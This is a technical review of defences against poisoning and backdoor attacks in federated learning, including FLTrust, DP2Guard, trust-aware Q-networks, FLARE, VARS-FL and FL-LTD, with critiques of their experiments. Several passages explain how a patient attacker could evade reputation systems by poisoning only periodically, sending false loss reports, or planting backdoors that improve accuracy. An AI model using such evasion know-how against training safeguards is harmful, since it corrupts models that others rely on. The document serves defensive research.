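The most obvious objection is that a root dataset of 100 examples cannot represent a varied fleet. If it contains only camera footage, an honest doorbell's update may score no better than an attacker's.

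Cao and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by drawing too many root examples from a single class. On CIFAR-10, an unbiased root dataset has 10% of its examples in each of the ten classes. The table shows the error as one class's share rises.

| Share of root examples from one class | Error with no attack | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
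| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias in the root examples does little harm, but at 80% bias the model is no better than guessing, even without an attack. Bias did less harm on the phone-sensor data. With 80% of the root examples from one activity, the error was 7% without an attack and 48% under the worst one. None of these tests covers other differences that matter in IoT fleets, such as camera angle, lighting or the age of a sensor.

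Rassou and Gonzalez instead divide clients into groups with similar data and give each group a small local server, called a fog node, with its own root dataset. Each fog node runs FLTrust on its group, and a central server averages the groups' updates. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 32% to 48% under an attack designed for Krum, and from 33% to 52% under one designed for the trimmed mean, but it lowered accuracy from 53% to 50% under label flipping. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that a group of ten clients leaves less room for error than a pool of 100.

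The ten groups also needed 1,000 root examples instead of 100. When the researchers divided 100 examples among the groups, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96% to 79%. Grouping could also help an attacker who controls every device of one type. If those devices form a group, all the updates reaching their fog node are malicious, and the central server averages the result without scoring it.

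The method did less well on real photos from wildlife cameras in three African landscapes. Plain averaging was the most accurate with no attack, under label flipping and under the attack designed for the trimmed mean. That last attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%, while the grouped version's fell only from 65% to 60%. Even within one landscape, photos varied with weather, time of day and camera position, so a local root dataset was a poor match for some clients. Training lasted only 200 rounds, which may also have affected the comparison.

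A root dataset must also be clean. Cao and colleagues recommend that the operator's staff create it, which works for typed text or handwritten digits. This is harder for network traffic, because an engineer who recorded the traffic of a brand-new TV box could also record malware installed at the factory.

Even if the server's own traffic is clean, it might not protect an intrusion detector such as DÏoT. Like the honest gateways' data, it contains no attack packets, so a poisoned gateway whose traffic is mostly genuine could still get a high trust score.

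### When secure aggregation hides the updates

FLTrust has to read each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the usual technique, in which pairs of clients add random masks that cancel in the total. Suppose two clients have changes of 0.20 and 0.10 and agree on the random number 7.31. One sends 7.51 and the other −7.21. The server can add these to get the correct total of 0.30, but a cosine computed from either masked number would be meaningless.

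Other robust aggregation rules face the same conflict, as *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) notes.

Without secure aggregation, the server sees each client's update, which can reveal information about that client's data. *Federated Art Chase* tested what a curious server could learn from one client that had trained its last layer for a single step on five sketches. A simple rule recovered four of the five labels, and a tuned search recovered all five, though the server could not recreate the drawings. When the server saw only the combined update of five or ten clients, it estimated the number of sketches in each class less accurately than if it had assumed equal numbers. A factory's update could similarly reveal which faults its machines have had.

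According to *PRoVeFL* (2026), schemes that try to provide both privacy and filtering often need a lot of computation and communication or rely on relaxed trust assumptions, and they tend to support only simple rules such as limiting the length of an update.

*DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for industrial IoT, divides the work between two servers that must not collude. Each client splits its update into two random-looking pieces and sends one to each server. A change of 0.20 might become 5.20 for the primary server and −5.00 for the secondary one. Each server averages the pieces it received and subtracts that average from each one. The primary server then sends its results to the secondary server, which adds each client's two results together. This cancels the random parts and leaves each client's difference from the average update.

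DP2Guard uses no root dataset. The secondary server measures how far each client's update departs along the main direction in which the updates vary, and how similar it is to the others. It then sorts the clients into two clusters and, if these are far enough apart, treats the smaller one as malicious. It also keeps a running trust score for each client, which both servers use to weight their pieces of the updates. The two results add up to the merged update.

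Han and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated clients on a workstation, using standard image datasets instead of industrial data. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data with 40% malicious clients, their method reached 64.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 60.7% for FLTrust and 10.0% for plain averaging.

DP2Guard takes much less computation than methods that work on encrypted numbers, but it has several drawbacks. Each client uploads two full-size pieces, or about 13.3 megabytes instead of 6.7 for McMahan and colleagues' larger digit recogniser. The secondary server compares every pair of clients, so 50 clients require 1,225 comparisons. The servers also exchange results through a blockchain, a shared record kept by several machines, more than two-thirds of which must be trustworthy. Because DP2Guard compares clients with one another, it needs most clients to be honest,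 which FLTrust does not.

Its privacy is also weaker than Han and colleagues claim. They present a proof that neither server learns anything about an individual update, but the secondary server can work out every update exactly. Suppose three clients have changes of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. The secondary server sees their differences from the average, which are 0, −0.10 and +0.10. If it assigns weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the published merged update is 0.18. The weighted differences add up to −0.02, so the average must be 0.20, and adding this to each difference gives all three changes. The secondary server can do this without colluding with the other server, so clients have to trust it as much as they would trust a single server running FLTrust.

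## Carrying reputation from round to round (trust-aware Q-networks, FLARE and VARS-FL)

FLTrust scores each update without regard to earlier rounds, so a client that sent poisoned updates in each of the last ten rounds enters the next one with no record against it. A server that keeps its scores can also use them to choose who trains next, which saves work in later rounds.

*Toward Secure Federated Learning for IoT Using DRL-Enabled Reputation Mechanism* (Al-Maslamani, Ciftler and colleagues, 2022) describes an early scheme of this kind for IoT. The server gives each device a reputation and uses reinforcement learning to select reliable ones. A device can get a poor reputation by poisoning, but also by moving around, running short of resources or losing its connection. The learning method, deep deterministic policy gradient, outputs continuous values, whereas a deep Q-network picks from a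 fixed list of actions. In simulations, it raised accuracy by more than 30% and converged better than a conventional reputation score or one based on a Q-network.

### Acting on a belief about hidden honesty

Palit's trust-aware deep Q-network, published in October 2025, also carries evidence forward, but uses it to weight updates. DDQN-Trust's scheduler treats its trust scores as known facts about each device. Palit instead treats a client's honesty as hidden, because the server sees only its effects. This makes the defence a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state. The usual solution is to act on a belief, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far.

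The server extracts three signals from each update:

- the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model
- how far the length of the update is from the median length
- how much the update changes accuracy on a small validation set that the server holds

Palit presents the method as suitable for secure aggregation, but all three signals require the server to read each client's update. A reduced version that uses only the cosine also requires this.

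Bayes' rule turns the signals into a belief. Palit gives no values for the probabilities involved, so the following ones are illustrative. Suppose 20% of clients are malicious, and that an update looks odd 60% of the time if it comes from a malicious client and 20% of the time if it comes from an honest one. After one odd update, the probability that the client is malicious is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.43

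A second odd update raises it to 69%, and an ordinary one then lowers it to 53%. No single update has to be conclusive.

The same arithmetic lets a patient attacker recover. Each unusual update triples the odds that the client is malicious, and each ordinary one halves them, so a client that sends one unusual update in every three looks slightly less suspicious after each cycle. Accumulating evidence cancels random errors but compounds systematic ones, so an honest client with unusual data can come to look malicious. If an honest doorbell among cameras sends updates that look unusual every time, the belief that it is malicious passes 98% after five rounds.

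### What the Q-network decides

The Q-network receives the signals and beliefs for all clients and decides whether to raise, lower or keep each one's trust score. Palit also gives a formula for the score:

new trust = old trust × (1 − 0.3A + 0.2C)

Here A measures how abnormal the update is, and C measures how much it contributes. If both range from 0 to 1, one thoroughly bad round lowers trust from 1 to 0.7, and two thoroughly good rounds restore it. A client could therefore poison every third round without a lasting loss of trust, as in FedPARL. The formula includes neither the belief nor the network's decision, and Palit does not explain how the three are related.

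The network's reward rises with accuracy and with penalties for malicious clients, and falls with penalties for honest clients and with the backdoor's success rate. Researchers can calculate the reward in a simulation, where they know the attackers and the trigger. An operator who needs the network would not know either, so would have to train the network on simulated attacks before using it against real ones.

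The server multiplies each client's usual weight by its trust score. In the formula as printed, the weights then no longer add up to 1. If one of five equally weighted clients has a trust score of 0.5 and the rest have 1, the weights add up to 0.9, and every parameter in the merged model shrinks by about a tenth. The code may correct this, since Palit's charts show normalised scores.

### A backdoor that grew under the defence

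Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 photos with ten clients, five of which trained in each round. A fifth of the clients were malicious and planted a backdoor by stamping a small pattern on a tenth of their images. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column gives the chance that the server ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

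| Round | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 20.4% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 56.8% | 26.1% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 62.3% | 42.9% | 0.50 |

The backdoor kept getting stronger while detection fell to chance. This is hard to reconcile with Palit's conclusion that evidence gathered over many rounds makes the model robust. One possible reason is that the simulation reassigns the malicious role each round. If the role moves between clients, a client's past behaviour is little help in predicting its next update.

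The baselines were three other ways of controlling the trust scores: random choices, linear Q-learning and a policy-gradient method. All three ended at about 16% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for the deep Q-network. The backdoor succeeded less often against them (27% to 36%, versus 41%), but these models had barely learned, which makes them a poor test of a backdoor. Palit claims that the method substantially outperforms fixed robust rules, but the experiments do not include Krum, the median, FLTrust or even plain averaging.

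From the most even data setting to the most uneven, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 46.5% and the backdoor's success rate rose from 44% to 61%. Detection improved slightly, from 0.51 to 0.58, but was still close to chance. Removing the validation signal raised the backdoor's success rate by 2.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

Trust scores don't affect which clients train. Five clients train in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 250 training runs. The Q-network can only discount a distrusted client's work after the client has done it.

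### FLARE's three scores and moving threshold

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, do use reputation to choose clients. Each client starts at 0.5, and the server combines three scores:

- Consistency compares the direction of an update with the client's own past updates.
- Anomaly measures how far the update is from the round's average, relative to the spread of all updates.
- Timing rewards regular participation and steady response times.

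The server reweights the scores each round, favouring whichever best separates trusted clients from suspicious ones. It also gives the anomaly score more weight early in training and the consistency score more weight later, when honest updates should have stabilised.

The anomaly score cannot work as printed. It penalises distances above 2.5, but the distance adds up deviations over every parameter, so an ordinary update to the 11.2-million-parameter model in the CIFAR-10 tests would have a distance of about 3,300. The researchers presumably divided by the number of parameters somewhere.

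The threshold for full trust moves as well:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.4 × convergence − 0.5 × share of suspicious clients

If convergence is 0.5 and 10% of clients look suspicious, the threshold is 0.65. A client scoring at least 0.65 counts fully, one between 0.325 and 0.65 counts partly, and the server discards updates from clients below 0.325. If the suspicious share rises to 40%, the threshold drops to 0.50. Younesi and colleagues intend this to avoid excluding too many clients during an attack, but an attacker could use a few devices for crude attacks to lower the threshold for the rest.

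Good behaviour adds 0.05 to a client's reputation and suspicious behaviour subtracts 0.15, so a client needs three good rounds to recover from one detected attack. This is stricter than FedPARL, where two are enough, but a client that poisons every fifth round still gains 0.05 per cycle.

The researchers simulated 100 clients, with ten training per round for 200 rounds. The table shows FLARE's accuracy with 20% malicious clients.

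| Attack | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photos) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Honest 70% of the time | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. Statistical mimicry, which the researchers designed, blends an honest update with a small, persistent drift. FLARE copes well with attackers whose updates stand out, including those that attack only occasionally, but ALIE still nearly destroys the model on the two harder datasets.

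Younesi and colleagues compared FLARE with seven other methods, including Krum, FLTrust and plain averaging, and report that it detected malicious clients best. Their detection figures are doubtful. The researchers give an F1 score of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 with no attack, when there were no malicious clients to detect. Under the ALIE attack, the scores of 0.863, 0.293 and 0.226 match the model's accuracy exactly, so they probably measure how well the model classifies images.

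FLARE can save computation because, in the experiments, the server drew clients at random from those with enough reputation. A client whose reputation falls too low stops training, while one whose weight is reduced still does all its work. But the algorithm as printed adjusts every client's reputation in every round, even if the client did not train. A client whose reputation falls below half the threshold loses 0.15 per round until it reaches zero, and it cannot improve its scores because the server no longer selects it. Younesi and colleagues say that temporarily unreliable clients can recover, but a doorbell that was unreliable for a week might never be selected again.

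### VARS-FL: reputation from validation loss

Lakas and Ferrag (2026), in *VARS-FL*, score clients by how much they help the model. After each round, the server tests every returned model on its own labelled validation data and records how far the loss has fallen. Suppose the loss was 0.80 before the round, and is 0.70 with client A's model, 0.76 with B's and 0.85 with C's. The improvements are 0.10, 0.04 and 0, since a harmful update counts as zero. Dividing by the largest gives scores of 1, 0.4 and 0, and the server raises the last to a small minimum. Reputation is then

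reputation = average of the last five scores × ln(1 + number of rounds trained)

Lakas and Ferrag intend quality to matter more than frequency, but a client that averages 0.5 over 15 rounds has a reputation of 1.39, while one that averages 0.8 over three rounds has only 1.11.

The server chooses ten of 100 clients at random for each of the first 15 rounds. After that, it chooses the seven clients with the highest reputations and draws three at random from the rest. Low scorers therefore skip training but can return at any time. A client outside the top seven has about a 3% chance of being chosen in each round, or one turn in 31 rounds on average. About a fifth of clients will not have trained by the end of the random phase, so many of them could wait a long time to show how useful their data are.

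The test used Edge-IIoTset, a collection of IoT network traffic with one normal class and 14 kinds of attack. Each client held 426 to 5,152 examples from one to 15 classes. Oort and Power-of-Choice, two of the baselines, favour clients whose own data give a high loss. Macro F1 counts every class equally, so it reflects how well the detector handles rare attacks.

| Selection method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Rounds to 80% accuracy (three runs) |
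|---|---|---|---|
| Random (FedAvg) | 76.7% | 0.557 | 99, never, never |
| Oort | 68.7% | 0.518 | never, never, never |
| Power-of-Choice | 79.3% | 0.593 | 99, 93, 67 |
| VARS-FL | 81.9% | 0.642 | 63, 60, 58 |

"Never" means not within 100 rounds. In the first run, VARS-FL needed 630 local training runs to reach 80%, 36% fewer than the 990 needed with random selection.

The server's checking offsets this. Lakas and Ferrag call the extra computation modest next to the clients' training, but it appears to be larger, based on their own figures. Testing ten models on 110,407 examples takes about 18 billion multiplications per round, while the ten clients together need about 5 billion for three epochs, assuming a training step takes three times as much computation as a prediction. With a smaller validation set of 2,250 examples, 150 per class, checking falls to about 8% of the clients' computation.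 Accuracy then drops by only 0.2 points, although precision drops by 6.

Lakas and Ferrag assume that every client is honest and varied only how uneven the data were, so they did not test the security of VARS-FL. Backdoors would be a serious risk, because an update that improves ordinary accuracy while planting a backdoor earns a high score, which leads the server to select the attacker more often. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns more generally that malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to make the server more likely to choose them.

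Tests of a similar score support the concern. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) tested AutoDFL, which ranks clients by how much they improve validation performance and keeps the best 13 of 20. When the data was uneven and six of the clients planted backdoors, AutoDFL caught between 39% and 54% of the attackers. Dropping seven clients at random would catch 35% on average.

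### How often honest clients lose their place

Uneven data raise the risk of wrongly excluding honest clients, and a reputation system can make that mistake last. In *MURIM*, Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) simulated 100 clients, ten of which lied about their resources or did not follow the privacy settings, and removed any client whose reliability fell below a threshold. With evenly distributed data, the server removed all ten of these clients and no honest ones. The next table shows the results with uneven data, averaged over several runs.

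| Dataset | Threshold | Honest clients removed (of 90) | Liars left (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.07 | 0 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| MNIST | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0 |
| ADULT (census records) | 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| ADULT | 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 |
| ADULT | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 |

No threshold in these tests removed every dishonest client and kept every honest one. On ADULT, raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 removed five more honest clients and no additional dishonest ones.

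*RIFLE* (Arefijamal, Ahmadlou and colleagues, 2026) measured the same error for a method that compares clients' predictions on a shared public dataset. With uneven data, the method wrongly flagged between 2% and 8% of honest clients. The figure varies by dataset, and the paper's text and charts disagree. They disagree more about a rival method, FedBary, for which the text gives 23% and the chart 13%.

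Bouchiha and Blanc found that honest updates were rejected at much higher rates under backdoor attacks. Their own method rejected 22% to 26% of them, and one that filters by the median rejected 46% to 47%. These rates were almost the same with even and uneven data, so uneven data cannot be the main cause. The main cause is probably a fixed quota. Their version of Multi-Krum keeps 13 of 20 updates in every round, so it discards 35% of honest updates when nobody is attacking. When six clients attack, only one of the seven rejected updates has to be honest, which is 7% of the updates from the 14 honest clients.

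This also explains why Multi-Krum's false-alarm rate for honest clients rose from 7% when the attack began in the first round to 26% when it began in round 60. Averaging 60 quiet rounds at 35% and 40 attacked rounds at 7% would give 24%, which accounts for most of the rise. Bouchiha and Blanc instead suggest that a late attacker has had time to blend in.

When the server bans an honest client, training loses that client's data. *PoCQ* (2026), on federated learning for healthcare, therefore proposes permanently removing clients only on evidence that no honest participant could produce. An unusual cosine similarity or a poor validation score would not meet that standard, though a signed record of tampering from Sentinel's protected recorder would come closer.

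### Forgiveness and false reports

How quickly a server forgives matters to honest clients and attackers alike. Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, make this an explicit setting. Their method, FL-LTD, tracks the training loss that each client reports and calculates its relative change:

change = |loss now − loss before| / loss before

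A large jump in loss suggests poisoning, while a loss that stays high and hardly moves suggests a free rider. The server gives a flagged client a low weight for M rounds, then restores its full weight if nothing else looks wrong. No client is excluded, so they all keep training and the method saves no computation.

Bhaskar and colleagues do not give a value for M. To see what M controls, suppose the server flags an attacker in half of all rounds and an honest client in 5% of them, independently each round.

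| M | Rounds in which the attacker has full weight | Rounds in which an honest client has reduced weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

A long memory removes nearly all of the attacker's influence but also penalises honest clients much of the time. If uneven data raised the false-alarm rate to 25%, even an M of 3 would penalise an honest client in 58% of rounds. The penalty is also the same for a tenth offence as for a first. If M grew with each repeat offence, the server could lift the penalty quickly after an isolated mistake and still contain a persistent attacker.

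All of this relies on clients reporting their loss truthfully. A poisoner could keep full weight by reporting a loss that falls by a steady 10% per round (2.00, 1.80, 1.62 and so on). A free rider could do the same without training.

The experiment does not show whether FL-LTD can handle such lies. Five clients, one of which manipulated its reported loss, trained on handwritten digits for 20 rounds. Accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain averaging. But plain averaging ignores reported losses, so a false report alone could not have harmed it. Either the malicious client also sent bad updates, which the paper does not describe, or something else differed between the two runs.

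Checking the reported loss against the update makes lying less effective. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes a test with 200 clients and highly uneven data, in which 40% of clients reversed their updates and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The false reports increased these clients' weight for a while. But their updates conflicted more with the combined update as their weight grew, and the server eventually reduced their weight to zero. A backdoor update that mostly agrees with the honest ones would create much less conflict, so a false loss could protect it for longer.
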